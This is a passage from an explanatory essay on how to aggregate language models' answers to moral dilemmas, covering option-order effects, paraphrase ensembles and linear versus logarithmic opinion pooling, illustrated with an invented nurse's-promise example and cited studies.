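The model may also have no stance to recover, a possibility Libert and colleagues acknowledged when wording changed the answers. In that case, 0.60 would describe only the two prompts taken together.

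The same doubt could arise with a model that has no order effect. Guda and colleagues trained models to vary less between orders, and added a penalty to discourage them from doing so by giving every option the same probability. Deciding between the explanations requires evidence beyond the two orders, such as how the model answers the same question in another format.

An operator who doesn't trust the average can instead use a tie rule: take the more probable verdict in each order, and record a tie if the two verdicts differ. Under this rule, wordings 1 and 2 are ties and wording 3 gives "keep". Averaging gives "break" probabilities of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.125, so it returns "break" for the first two wordings. The tie rule is more cautious, and a nurse who hears "tie" learns that the model's answer depends on something irrelevant. But the rule discards the strength of the preference, so probabilities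 of 0.99 and 0.49 count as a tie, just as 0.51 and 0.49 do.

The tie rule also works badly with a single reply per order. Under wording 1, the two replies would both be "break" in 27% of cases, both be "keep" in 7%, and tie in 66%. But a model with no order effect, which had a 0.60 probability of answering "break" in both orders, would also tie 48% of the time by chance. With three or more options, the operator must also decide how many of the orders have to agree.

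### When the letters move too

Options with letters can be reordered in several ways. In *Unveiling the Bias Impact on Symmetric Moral Consistency of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested twelve models on 1,367 moral scenarios, each with two possible actions labelled A and B. A model has symmetric moral consistency if it chooses the same action after a swap. The researchers tried swapping the texts while the letters stayed in place, swapping the letters while the texts stayed in place, and swapping whole lines so that each text kept its letter.

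Averaging over swaps of whole lines, letter and text together, cancels a preference for a position but keeps a preference for a letter. A model that always picks A chooses the same action after such a swap, so it looks perfectly consistent. A model that always picks the top line also looks perfectly consistent if only the letters change. For Llama-2-13b, which tended to choose B, the scores from these two tests differed by almost 80 percentage points on ambiguous scenarios. Swapping the texts while keeping the letters fixed cancels both preferences, because each action appears once at the top as A and once at the bottom as B.

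The average consistency score was 84.8% on scenarios with a clear answer and 60.7% on ambiguous ones. The models are old, but the pattern is plausible, since a small bias can decide a close question without changing the answer to a clear one. Choi and colleagues likewise found that preferences for particular letters were stronger on questions the models answered wrongly. Averaging therefore has the most effect on disputed moral questions, where the preference that remains afterwards is also likely to be weak.

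### Splitting a yes-or-no answer

Huang separated more of these effects in newer models. His study covers ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families in 23 configurations, which differ mainly in how much reasoning he requested. Each of its 20 dilemmas, in areas such as assisted dying and redistribution, is a choice between breaking a moral rule for the greater good and following the rule. The main results use 18 of them, leaving out two about a vet that some models refused to answer. The question formats include yes-or-no questions, choices between letters, numerical ratings and free text.

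The analysis starts from pairs of questions that differ in one feature, such as option order. Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses the greater-good course when that course comes first, and p₋ the probability when it comes second. Huang then computes

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 and b = p₊ − p₋.

Here z estimates the stance and b the pull of the feature. For wording 1, with "break" as the course, z is 0.20 and b is 0.60. The value of z is the averaged probability, 0.60, rescaled to run from −1 to 1 (2 × 0.60 − 1 = 0.20). The same formulas work for other features, such as whether "yes" or "no" is the answer that endorses the course.

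To study that feature, Huang asked the model whether it approved of a course of action and, in a separate call, whether it opposed it. He offered the answers in both orders, "yes or no" and "no or yes". A coherent model that approves of a course should deny opposing it, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning often failed to do this. When "yes" came first in the instructions, the model endorsed the greater-good course 91 percentage points less often when endorsing it required answering "yes" than when it required answering "no" (a contrast of −0.91).

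Let d₁ be this contrast with "yes" first and d₂ the contrast with "no" first. A pull towards a word has the same sign in both, while a pull towards a position changes sign, so

word = (d₁ + d₂)/2 and position = (d₁ − d₂)/2.

For Sonnet 4.5, the word part was −0.70, a pull towards "no", and the position part was −0.21, a pull towards whichever answer came last. The two add up to −0.91, the contrast when "yes" came first, and imply a contrast of −0.49 when "no" came first. Averaging over the two orders would remove the −0.21 and leave the −0.70. To cancel the −0.70, the operator would also have to ask the opposite question. These figures are tentative because only 736 of the 1,728 planned sets of replies for this configuration were complete and readable.

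### A pull towards the affirmative verdict

Without reasoning, GPT-5.6-Luna showed little sign of the problem. Its contrast was −0.08, with a confidence interval that included zero, and the word part was only −0.03. But a small contrast can also result from two opposite tendencies that cancel. "Yes" is both a word and a verdict, because it affirms whatever the question proposes, so a tendency to affirm can offset a tendency to avoid the word "yes".

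Huang separated them by using letters for the answers, as in "A for yes or B for no". He made eight versions by varying whether the question said "approve" or "oppose", which letter meant yes, and which answer came first. With letters and positions balanced, Luna still had a pull of +0.42 towards yes (95% interval 0.27 to 0.58), which corresponds to answering yes about 71% of the time across the "approve" and "oppose" questions. A coherent model would answer yes exactly half the time, because for each course it would answer yes to one question and no to the other. Luna must sometimes have answered yes both when asked if it approved of a course and when asked if it opposed it.

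Balancing the order of "yes" and "no" can't expose this pull towards "yes", because "yes" is the affirmative verdict in either position. Averaging the approve and oppose questions cancels the pull from the stance, but a contrast near zero doesn't reveal that the pull exists. A nurse who asked only "Do you approve of breaking the promise?" would get an answer tilted towards approval, and if she asked only about opposing it, the answer would be tilted towards opposition.

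The pull appeared with all five pairs of labels that Huang crossed fully and at all three levels of requested reasoning, ranging from +0.16 to +0.42. But its size depended heavily on how he reversed the question. When he rewrote the whole question instead of replacing "approve" with "oppose", the pull fell from +0.42 to +0.13, with an interval that included zero, and the word part went from −0.03 to −0.29. The +0.42 therefore applies to one way of reversing the question and may not be a general trait of the model.

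Reasoning changed these pulls unevenly. Luna's pull towards affirming fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then +0.22 as requested effort rose from none to low to high, while its ordinary contrast stayed between −0.07 and −0.09. Sonnet 4.5's contrast moved 0.70 closer to zero. In Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning weakened the position pull from −0.13 to −0.02, but Huang detected no change in the word pull. Models also don't always reason when asked to. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 used no reasoning tokens in 96.5% of calls.

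### When a firm stance hides the pull

A small order effect can also mean that the model has firm views on the questions in the test. Huang describes the relation with a logistic model:

p₊ = σ((θ + m)/s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m)/s), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The stance θ runs from −1 to 1, m is the distance by which the feature shifts it, and s controls how gradually the answer changes as the stance crosses zero. Suppose m and s are both 0.2. If θ is 0, the two orders give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. If θ is 0.8, they give 0.99 and 0.95. The feature shifts the stance by the same distance in both cases, but the probabilities differ noticeably only when the model is undecided.

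GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas and still showed little pull from words, which is fairly good evidence that it resists that pull. Gemini 3 Flash also had a small contrast, but it was close to undecided on only three dilemmas, and the fitted model suggests that its firm views hid sizeable word and position pulls in opposite directions.

If the logistic model is right, it is better to average the log-odds than the probabilities. The log-odds of p₊ are (θ + m)/s and those of p₋ are (θ − m)/s, so the pull m cancels and their mean is θ/s. This mean has the same sign as the stance θ, but recovering θ itself requires an estimate of s. For wording 1, the log-odds are 2.20 and −0.85, and their mean corresponds to a probability of 0.66, whereas averaging the probabilities gives 0.60.

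The strength of the pull, m/s, is half the difference between the log-odds for the two orders. It is 0.63 for wording 2 and 0.78 for wording 3. The pull is stronger under wording 3, even though the two orders differ by 30 percentage points under wording 2 and only 15 under wording 3.

The recovery is exact only if the feature shifts the stance equally far in both directions, which cannot be checked with only two numbers. Huang tested the logistic model on Claude Haiku 4.5 with ten new dilemmas, and fixed his predictions before reading the yes-or-no answers. The average pulls were close to his predictions. The pull for words was −0.49 (predicted −0.44), and the pull for position was −0.32 (predicted −0.37). Predictions for single dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39. For position, reusing the average from the old dilemmas would have been more accurate. The logistic model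 seems a fair summary of behaviour across many dilemmas, but it is weak support for replacing 0.60 with 0.66 on one question about a nurse.

### Whether there is a judgment underneath

If an averaged answer reflects a stance, other formats should recover the same stance. Huang tested this with ratings and free text. Models rated how acceptable each course of action was, using 24 combinations of scale, wording, scale direction and course. The stance θ is the average rating of the greater-good course minus that of the other course. In the median configuration, estimates from equivalent forms had a spread of about 0.14 on the scale from −1 to 1, while word and position effects in yes-or-no questions were as large as 0.9. Only about a tenth of the raw variation between forms came from chance differences between repeated replies, so sampling the same form more often would have reduced it very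 little.

The free-text prompts offered no letters, no "yes" or "no" and no list of options, but the transcribers from both model families still found a clear commitment in 97.5% of 23,035 replies.

Huang correlated the results across dilemmas within each of the 21 configurations that had free text. The transcribed decisions had a median correlation of 0.87 with both the ratings and the balanced yes-or-no answers. This agreement is hard to explain if the models have no stance and each format produces its own answers. Averaging over balanced forms appears to recover something that the other formats also measure.

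The study has several limits. The dilemmas are well known and may have appeared in the models' training data. The stories never changed, so the agreement does not show that a retold story would get the same judgment. The confidence intervals rest on at most 18 dilemmas and are not adjusted for the large number of comparisons. Providers can also change a hosted model between tests.

A correlation across dilemmas also depends heavily on the clear cases. On a dilemma named after Robin Hood, Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a stance of −0.95, with a spread of 0.08 between forms. On one version of a Sahara ransom dilemma, its stance was +0.04, with a spread of 0.16. The first result is good evidence of a stable judgment, but the second is compatible with a weak stance in either direction or with none. The nurse's question under wording 1 is much closer to the second, because z is 0.20 and the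 pull is three times as large.

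## Which rewordings of a question should be averaged, and with what weights?

After averaging over option orders, the nurse example has three probabilities of "break", one for each wording: 0.60, 0.55 and 0.125. A paraphrase ensemble then averages these three. Unlike option orders, rewordings can't all be listed and have no obvious weighting, so the operator has to choose which to include and how to weight them, and in this example the verdict depends on that choice.

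### The method and its formula

The method comes from *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi et al., 2023), which surveyed 28 language models. Each survey scenario describes a situation and two possible actions. One action is clearly better in the 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, such as whether a driver should stop for a pedestrian, but neither is clearly better in the 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, such as whether to tell a white lie.

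The researchers put every scenario into three question templates, named A/B, Repeat and Compare, with the two actions in both orders. That made six question forms per scenario, the same layout as the six cells of the nurse example. They sampled replies to each form at temperature 1 and matched each reply to an action. If Z is the set of forms and p(z) is the weight of form z, the averaged probability of action a in scenario x is

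P(a | x) = Σ P(a | z(x)) · p(z), summed over all forms z in Z.

Scherrer and colleagues gave all six forms the same weight, but they don't claim that equal weights are correct. They say that p(z) should reflect how users ask questions, but that this is hard to model, so the analyst has to choose the weights. They warn that different choices can lead to different conclusions about the model.

The average also hides how much the forms disagree. The survey measures this disagreement using entropy, which for two options runs from 0 bits (a certain answer) to 1 bit (an even split). In the nurse example, the probability of "break" averages 0.425 across the six cells. That average has an entropy of 0.98 bits, so the model looks almost undecided. But the entropies of the separate cells average only 0.70 bits, and the remaining 0.28 bits come from disagreement between cells. A model that answered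 "break" 42.5% of the time in every cell would have the same average with no such disagreement. Some models in the survey seemed uncertain about clear scenarios because their answers changed with the question form, while others were uncertain under every form.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, used the same average to study how models respond when a dilemma's context changes. They took 302 of the high-ambiguity scenarios, in which one action breaks a moral rule, and wrote up to three variants of each. One variant spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, one described the victims' suffering vividly, and one replaced a stranger with someone close, such as a family member. They collected 60 replies per version from each of 22 models, ten for each question form. Nearly all the models became more likely to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15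 percentage points. In a survey of 132 people covering 20 scenarios, answers shifted in the same direction, but the close relationship had the largest effect on people, about 12 points, whereas most models responded most to the spelled-out benefit.

Equal weights are easier to defend in this kind of study because both versions of a scenario go through the same six forms, so any template effect that is equal in both cancels out of the difference. In a verdict on a single dilemma, the effect doesn't cancel. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that the study used only three templates and no morally irrelevant edits for comparison. Some of the shift might come from adding any sentence at all, although it is hard to see why an irrelevant sentence would push nearly every model towards breaking rules.

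### How the choice of wordings decides the verdict

The table shows how the combined answer to the nurse's question changes when the operator changes the list of wordings and weights them all equally. A near-copy is a wording so similar to another that the model answers both with the same probability.

| Wordings in the ensemble | Average probability of "break" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.425 | Keep |
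| 1 and 2 | 0.575 | Break |
| 1, 2, 3 and a near-copy of 3 | 0.35 | Keep |
| 1, 2, 3 and three near-copies of 1 | 0.51 | Break |

If wordings 1 and 2 split the remaining weight equally, the verdict is "keep" whenever wording 3 has more than a sixth of the total. Facts about nurses or promises don't determine whether wording 3 should have that much weight.

An operator could try to merge near-copies so that they count once, but this requires choosing a measure of similarity and a cut-off, which are two more free parameters. Generating hundreds of rewordings makes the average stable, but it still depends on who or what wrote them. A different writer, or a different model with a different instruction, would produce a different mix and perhaps a different verdict.

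Some evidence suggests that models respond differently depending on who wrote the text. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) added two options to each of 307 two-option dilemmas, one a compromise and the other an attempt to reframe the conflict. People wrote the added options for 164 dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143. Fifteen models chose an added option 41.0% of the time when a person had written it and 82.0% when GPT-5 had. Human participants chose the added options at nearly equal rates, 60.4% and 62.2% respectively.

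The two groups of options belonged to different dilemmas, so the gap could partly reflect the dilemmas. The study also varied who wrote the options, whereas a paraphrase ensemble varies the wording of the question. Still, when one model writes the rewordings and another answers them, the writer's style may affect the answers.

### How much rewording changes real verdicts

The nurse's figures are invented, but *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (March 2026) provides real ones. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 2,939 dilemmas posted in early 2025 on r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where users describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote the posts in eleven ways. Four other models then judged them, choosing from five verdicts: the narrator was at fault, the other party was, everyone was, no one was, or more information was needed. This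 produced 129,156 judgments of rewritten posts. A judgment counted as a flip if it differed from the model's most common verdict over three runs on the original post.

Three of the rewrites were surface edits, such as removing a background sentence or adding a remark about the weather, and flipped 7.5% of verdicts. Two rewrites changed the viewpoint of the story and flipped 24.3%. The other six added a persuasive line, such as one saying that the narrator's friends agreed with them, and flipped 10.8%.

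| Model | Flips after surface edits | Flips after viewpoint changes | Dilemmas where three runs on the original disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 9.8% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits mostly produce no more flips than chance, because the models disagreed with themselves on 4% to 13% of dilemmas. This comparison probably understates the edits' effect. The self-disagreement figure counts every dilemma on which three runs were not unanimous, whereas a flip means that one new run differed from the usual verdict. If a model departs from its usual verdict in one run out of ten, three runs will fail to agree about 27% of the time. Chance alone would therefore cause flips at perhaps a third to two thirds of the rate in the last column.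 For GPT-4.1 that is between 1% and 3%, well below the 7.3% that surface edits produced.

Much of the apparent effect of viewpoint may come from asking whether the narrator is at fault instead of whether they are an asshole. The third-person version, which calls the narrator "the main person", flipped 27.3% of verdicts, but the first-person version flipped 21.3%, even though the original posts were already in the first person. That version mainly removed the forum's language, so that "Am I the asshole?" became "Am I at fault?". The evaluation prompts in the paper's appendix also use different questions and answer labels for the rewritten versions. A person can be at fault for an honest mistake without being an asshole, so a model that changes its verdict might be answering both questions correctly.

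### Explanation first or verdict first

The researchers also varied the instructions without changing the story. In the main experiment, the models gave a verdict and then explained it. On 100 unedited posts, asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts, from 13% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 30% for Qwen2.5-72B. Moving the instructions into the system prompt, a separate message that sets up the model's task, changed 22.5%. Across 1,200 original and rewritten posts, the structured formats agreed with one another only 67.6% of the time. The models blamed everyone or no one more often when the explanation came first (20.5% of verdicts, against 15.2%).

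The paper treats these format choices as the largest source of instability, but the samples differ. The 1,200 posts included equal numbers from four verdict categories. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed only the other party, and those verdicts were the most stable. A sample with fewer of them will show more flips whatever the researchers vary, so the 22.8% can't be compared directly with the 7.5% for surface edits.

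Asking for the explanation before the verdict doesn't change the moral question, but it means the explanation can influence the verdict, which it can't do if it comes afterwards. An operator who wants a considered answer therefore has a reason to use only explanation-first prompts. An operator who wants to know what users of a particular product will read should copy that product's format. Neither purpose supports the default of giving explanation-first and verdict-first prompts equal weight.

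### Deciding that two wordings ask the same question

A paraphrase ensemble should contain only wordings that ask the same moral question, meaning that the differences between them are morally irrelevant. Deciding which differences are morally irrelevant is itself a moral judgment, so someone has to make moral judgments before the procedure can be used. If the operator makes them, the aggregate partly reflects the operator's own views. If the model makes them, its judgments of equivalence may also change with the wording, so they would need an ensemble of their own.

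Suppose wording 3 of the nurse's question says the patient trusted the nurse to keep her word, while the other wordings mention only a promise. One operator may think every promise involves trust, so wording 3 only adds emotional pressure and its 0.125 is an error to average away. Another may think breaking a promise is wrong because it betrays someone's trust. For that operator, only wording 3 draws attention to the main reason, and 0.60 and 0.55 are the errors. The operators disagree about the ethics of promising, and averaging can't settle their dispute because they would average different wordings.

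In the context study, for example, Sauter and Schirmer spelled out the benefit of breaking a rule by adding phrases such as "to prevent greater loss of life", while keeping the outcomes the same. They regard the addition as morally relevant context, so they report the resulting shift as a finding. A researcher who thought the benefit was already obvious from the story could call the same text a paraphrase and average the shift away. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva concede that their viewpoint rewrites may change who seems to be acting, how visible the intentions are and how close the reader feels to the people involved, any of which can matter morally.

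The problem extends to the instruction at the end of the prompt. Choi and colleagues originally told models to consider whether each option was ethical, feasible and helpful in resolving the conflict. When they used a neutral instruction instead, all 12 models they tested chose the compromise or the reframed option less often. GPT-4o chose one of these options 56.0% of the time under the original instruction, 46.3% under the neutral one, 40.7% when the prompt mentioned only ethics and 59.0% when it stressed resolving the conflict. Claude Opus 4.5 instead chose them more often under the ethics-only instruction (60.3%) than under the neutral one (53.4%).

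An operator could easily write five prompts that all ask for the "most appropriate" option and mention resolving the conflict. Averaging them would reduce the effect of their other differences but keep the push towards compromise. An operator who added the ethics-only prompt would have to decide whether "most ethical" and "most appropriate" mean the same thing. Some philosophers think that what a person should do, all things considered, can differ from what morality requires, in which case the two phrases have different meanings.

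Not every judgment of equivalence is doubtful. People who disagree about the nurse can still agree that the weather is irrelevant, so if an ensemble varied only the weather, the judgment that its rewordings are equivalent would be safer than the verdict it returned. The circularity is a problem where people disagree about which details matter, as they often do in disputed moral questions.

### Checking equivalence with human readers

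People can check the rewordings. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two reviewers read 100 rewritten dilemmas, and both judged that all 100 preserved the core conflict. This is good evidence that the rewriting model didn't produce different stories.

The reviewers agreed much less about details. One reported unintended changes in 19 of the texts and the other in 8. Since they gave the same answer on 75 texts, they must have both reported a change in only one text, which is about what we would expect if they had marked texts at random. Most of the changes were minor changes in tone or placement, but the two operators in the nurse example disagree about tone and emphasis.

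More reviewers would make the check more reliable, particularly if they held different moral views. If people who would keep the promise and people who would break it both accept two wordings as equivalent, neither side can easily complain that the list favours the other. The check still relies on moral judgment, but one that both sides share. However, the reviewers may reject every wording that mentions anything contentious, and the remaining wordings may be too bland to bring out the considerations that matter.

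### Keeping to surface edits

Another reply is to allow only edits that nobody could think morally relevant, such as changes to punctuation or labels, but even these can change many answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, tested one such edit on prompts from the Moral Machine, an experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. Changing only the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed 53% of the answers from Llama 2 7B, 38% from Mistral 7B, 36% from Llama 3 8B and 20% from Llama 3.1 70B.

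They then compared 16 formulations, which combined the two sets of labels with reversed options, different separators and other small changes. The share of answers that stayed the same across all 16 was 0% for Llama 2 7B, 0.01% for Mistral 7B, 1.28% for Llama 3 8B and 12.61% for Llama 3.1 70B. These are old models, and requiring 16 identical answers is a strict test, especially at a temperature of 0.6, where some answers will change by chance. But even a different separator between the instructions and the cases changed about 11% of the largest model's answers.

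Oh and Demberg also found that a fixed preference for a label can look like a moral preference. In an earlier study's scenarios, the option that saved more people was "Case 1" about three times as often as "Case 2". A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore have seemed to favor saving more people.

These results support averaging over surface edits, because the edits change verdicts and nobody would defend the changes on moral grounds. They don't determine the weights, since an operator can invent any number of labels and separators. A more serious limitation is that every surface edit keeps the emphasis of its base wording. If minor variants of wording 1 all gave probabilities near 0.60, their average would favour "break", while minor variants of wording 3, at around 0.125, would favour "keep". Restricting the ensemble to surface edits therefore avoids the dispute over equivalence,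 but it lets the operator's choice of base wording decide the verdict.

### Sampling the wordings people use

The remaining reply is that the weights should reflect how users ask, as Scherrer and colleagues suggest. An operator could collect real questions about deathbed promises and weight each kind of wording by how common it is. The average would then be the probability that a randomly chosen user would be told "break".

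This is the best answer for measuring how a model treats its users, although it takes a lot of data. If the nurse's three wordings were a random sample of users' wordings, their average of 0.425 would have a standard error of about 0.15, so the true average could easily be above one half. With the same spread between wordings, the operator would need about 43 wordings to reduce the standard error to 0.04. Sampling more chains for the original three wouldn't help, because the uncertainty comes from having so few wordings.

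The result would also depend on who the users are. If 10% of them wrote something like wording 3 and the rest were split evenly between wordings 1 and 2, the average would be 0.53 and the verdict "break". If 30% did, the average would be 0.44 and the verdict "keep". Hospital staff and the general public might well differ that much in their wording, and so might the general public from one year to the next. That is acceptable for measurement, because the model would be giving the two groups different advice. But whether the nurse may break her promise doesn't depend on how many people phrase the question a certain way.

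Real questions also carry the asker's slant. In the Reddit study, adding a line in which other people blamed the narrator raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points, and adding a line in which narrators defended themselves also raised it, by 1.9 points. A nurse who has already decided to tell the family will probably describe the promise differently from one who feels bound by it. Before averaging their questions, the operator must decide whether the differences are slant or information about two different situations. Sampling from users was supposed to avoid that judgment of equivalence.

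## Does the verdict depend on how the answers are combined?

After choosing the wordings and their weights, an operator still has to choose a rule for combining the answers. Suppose the operator keeps all three wordings of the nurse's question and weights them equally. The probabilities of "break" are 0.90 and 0.30 for wording 1, 0.70 and 0.40 for wording 2, and 0.20 and 0.05 for wording 3. Four reasonable rules for combining these six numbers don't all give the same verdict.

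### Four rules on one table

In a vote over cells, each cell counts once for its more probable verdict. Linear pooling takes the ordinary mean of the probabilities. Logarithmic pooling, also called geometric pooling, takes the mean of the log-odds and converts it back to a probability, P:

ln[P/(1 − P)] = (1/n) · Σ ln[pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)].

A two-stage vote averages each wording over its option orders, reads off one verdict per wording, and then takes a vote over the wordings.

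| Rule | Result for "break" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Vote over cells | 2 of 6 cells | Keep |
| Linear pooling | 0.425 | Keep |
| Logarithmic pooling | 0.40 | Keep |
| Two-stage vote | 2 of 3 wordings | Break |

The two-stage vote gives "break" because wordings 1 and 2, which average 0.60 and 0.55, each count as one vote for it. Wording 3 averages 0.125, much further from one half, but it also counts as only one vote. A party can similarly win an election by narrowly winning two districts out of three and heavily losing the third.

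The order of the steps matters because turning an average into a verdict discards the strength of the preference. An operator who only averages gets 0.425 for "break" whether they start with the option orders or the wordings. If the last step is a vote, the result depends on which they average first. Averaging over the wordings first gives "break" 0.60 when it is listed first and 0.25 when "keep" is listed first, so each option wins one order and the vote is tied.

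"Majority vote" can mean a vote over cells or a count of all replies. If the operator samples 100 replies per cell and counts all 600 together, about 255 are for "break" and 345 for "keep". This count amounts to linear pooling, since it estimates the mean of 0.425. It gives the same verdict as the vote over cells here, but the two can differ in other cases.

One argument for the two-stage vote is that it cancels the effect of option order before determining which option the model favours under each wording. Also, if emotional phrasing makes a model surer without giving it better reasons, the operator may want to count only which option the model favours under each wording, not how strongly. The drawback is that the result can depend on a single average close to one half. With 100 replies per cell, wording 2's average of 0.55 has a standard error of about 0.03, so in roughly 7% of repetitions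 it would fall below one half and the verdict would become "keep". By contrast, the mean over all six cells is more than four standard errors below one half.

### How much one extreme answer counts

Linear and logarithmic pooling always give the same verdict when they combine two equally weighted answers to a two-option question, such as the answers to one wording with the options in each order. The pooled probabilities can still differ. If p and q are the two answers' probabilities for the same option, their mean is above one half exactly when p is greater than 1 − q. The mean of their log-odds is above zero under the same condition, because the log-odds of 1 − q are those of q with the sign reversed.

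With three answers, linear and logarithmic pooling can give different verdicts. If three wordings give "break" probabilities of 0.80, 0.80 and 0.01, linear pooling gives 0.54 and logarithmic pooling gives 0.35. Logarithmic pooling averages the log-odds, which are about 1.4 for 0.80 and −4.6 for 0.01, so one near-certain answer outweighs two moderate ones. A weighted mean of the probabilities could also give 0.35, but only if the third answer had 57% of the weight.

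If the language model returned "break" under the third wording once in a thousand replies instead of once in a hundred, the result of linear pooling would fall only from 0.54 to 0.53, but the result of logarithmic pooling would fall from 0.35 to 0.20. The larger drop is sensible if near-certainty means the wording drew attention to a decisive consideration, but much less so if a phrase in the wording triggers a stock response. Huang's logistic model of order effects supports using log-odds here only if rewording shifts the language model's stance in the same additive way.

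In logarithmic pooling, a single probability of 0 makes the pooled result 0, whatever the other answers are. This is a practical problem because even if the true probability is 0.01, a sample of 100 replies has a 37% chance of containing no "break". The operator would then have to adjust the counts. Adding half a reply to each count gives a pooled result of 0.30, and adding a whole reply gives 0.35, so the size of the adjustment is another free parameter.

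### Merging and removing answers

Merging answer categories can reverse a plurality vote, as it did with the three kinds of reply about the nurse's promise. Likewise, a verdict against the narrator of a Reddit conflict could win with 40% of replies, even though the other 60% blame either the other party or no one. An operator can avoid this problem by reporting the share of replies in each category.

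With logarithmic pooling, however, the shares themselves depend on the categories. In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew (2024) give an example in which two forecasters both put the chance of no rain at one half but disagree about whether any rain would be heavy or light. If the categories are "rain" and "no rain", the pooled chance of no rain is one half. If heavy and light rain are separate categories, it rises slightly above one half, even though the forecasters agreed on it. This happens because the geometric mean falls below the ordinary average where forecasts differ, so the two kinds of rain lose probability to "no rain".

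This effect can reverse a moral verdict. Suppose the nurse has three options and the operator uses two new wordings, A and B (the figures are again invented).

| | Keep | Break after telling the patient | Break without telling the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording A | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Wording B | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Linear pool | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

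Under both wordings, the model mostly favours breaking the promise in some form, but logarithmic pooling over the three options gives "keep" 0.54. If the operator merges the two ways of breaking the promise before pooling, logarithmic pooling gives "break" 0.72. Linear pooling gives "break" a total of 0.71 whether the operator merges the two ways before or after pooling.

Removing an option has the opposite effect. Suppose the patient loses consciousness, so the operator drops "break after telling the patient" and rescales the other two probabilities to add up to 1. Linear pooling gives "break" 0.52 if the operator pools before dropping the option, but only 0.35 if the operator drops it first. Logarithmic pooling gives "break" 0.28 in either order because, as *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) explains, logarithmic pooling preserves the ratios between the remaining options when one is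 ruled out.

### What the axioms require

Researchers have studied these properties for decades as axioms of opinion pooling, the problem of combining several people's probabilities into one set. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) reviews the main results. Eventwise independence requires the pooled probability of an event to depend only on the individuals' probabilities for that event. Unanimity preservation requires that if all the individuals hold the same probabilities, the pool matches them. With more than two possible outcomes, only linear pooling, with equal or unequal weights, satisfies both.

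External Bayesianity requires that when everyone receives the same new information, the result is the same whether individuals update their probabilities before pooling or the group updates the pooled probabilities afterwards. Logarithmic pooling satisfies this, but linear pooling does so only if one person has all the weight. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) points out that this axiom and the one about merging events both require an operation to give the same result whether it is done before or after pooling. Both axioms are therefore about the order of steps, which is also what separated the two-stage vote from the others.

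With three or more outcomes, no acceptable rule satisfies all these axioms. Only linear pooling satisfies both eventwise independence and unanimity preservation, and adding external Bayesianity leaves only the versions in which one person decides everything. For yes-or-no judgments on connected questions, the first two requirements alone cause problems. According to *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, axioms of this kind lead to linear averaging for probabilities but to dictatorship for yes-or-no judgments.

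However, the requirements don't conflict when "break" and "keep" are the only options. Logarithmic pooling then satisfies eventwise independence too, because the probability of "keep" is one minus the probability of "break". It meets all three requirements, while linear pooling still fails external Bayesianity. So whether the axioms favour 0.35 over 0.54 in the earlier example depends on how much external Bayesianity matters.

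Elkin and Pettigrew doubt that it always does. In one of their examples, Daniel and Fang are equally expert about horses, but Daniel thought it likely that a horse called Sugar won yesterday's race and Fang thought it unlikely. When they learn that Sugar won, it seems reasonable to give Daniel more weight from then on, and updating a linear pool does this. External Bayesianity would rule this out if the two started with equal weights and the group wanted to keep using linear pooling.

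Eventwise independence also has critics. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) describes a man who asks two professors whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and how likely it is that Nixon is an extraterrestrial. A professor's answer to the second question can show that they aren't worth listening to on the first. An eventwise independent rule ignores that information because it uses only the probabilities they give for New Jersey.

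### One model instead of a panel

Dietrich and List argue that linear pooling can be justified as a fair way to represent people's opinions, but not as a way to make the best use of their evidence. Fairness gives an operator little reason to pool one model's answers linearly, since a wording of a question has no claim to equal representation. Dietrich and List mention a closer case, in which one person's different "selves" disagree about whether mountaineering is safe, but they treat it as another pooling problem and don't offer a special rule for it.

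Dietrich and List's distinction between shared and private evidence is more useful. If several experts each have different evidence for a claim, the group should be more confident than any of them, and Dietrich and List recommend multiplying their probabilities instead of averaging them. If the probability of "break" were 0.60 in all five cells, simple multiplication would raise the pooled probability to 0.88. But the cells come from the same model and describe the same case, so treating them as separate evidence would count much of the same information five times. Unanimity preservation therefore seems right for one model, and both linear and logarithmic pooling satisfy it.

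External Bayesianity is less compelling. When the operator pooled wordings A and B linearly and then dropped an option, wording A's share of the weight fell from 50% to 18%, because it had given 78% to the dropped option. That kind of adjustment is reasonable for Fang, who made a bad prediction, but wording A's answer wasn't a prediction that the patient would stay conscious, so there is no reason to discount it. The operator can also ask the model again with the new fact in the prompt. The new answers may differ from the rescaled old ones, and they are better evidence of how the model would answer in the new situation.

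Eventwise independence has a stronger practical case. Dietrich and List note that it prevents whoever sets the agenda from changing the probability of one event by adding or removing others. An operator could exert the same kind of influence by splitting "break" into two options. Linear pooling keeps that split from changing the total for "break" if the model answers both versions of the question consistently, which isn't guaranteed.

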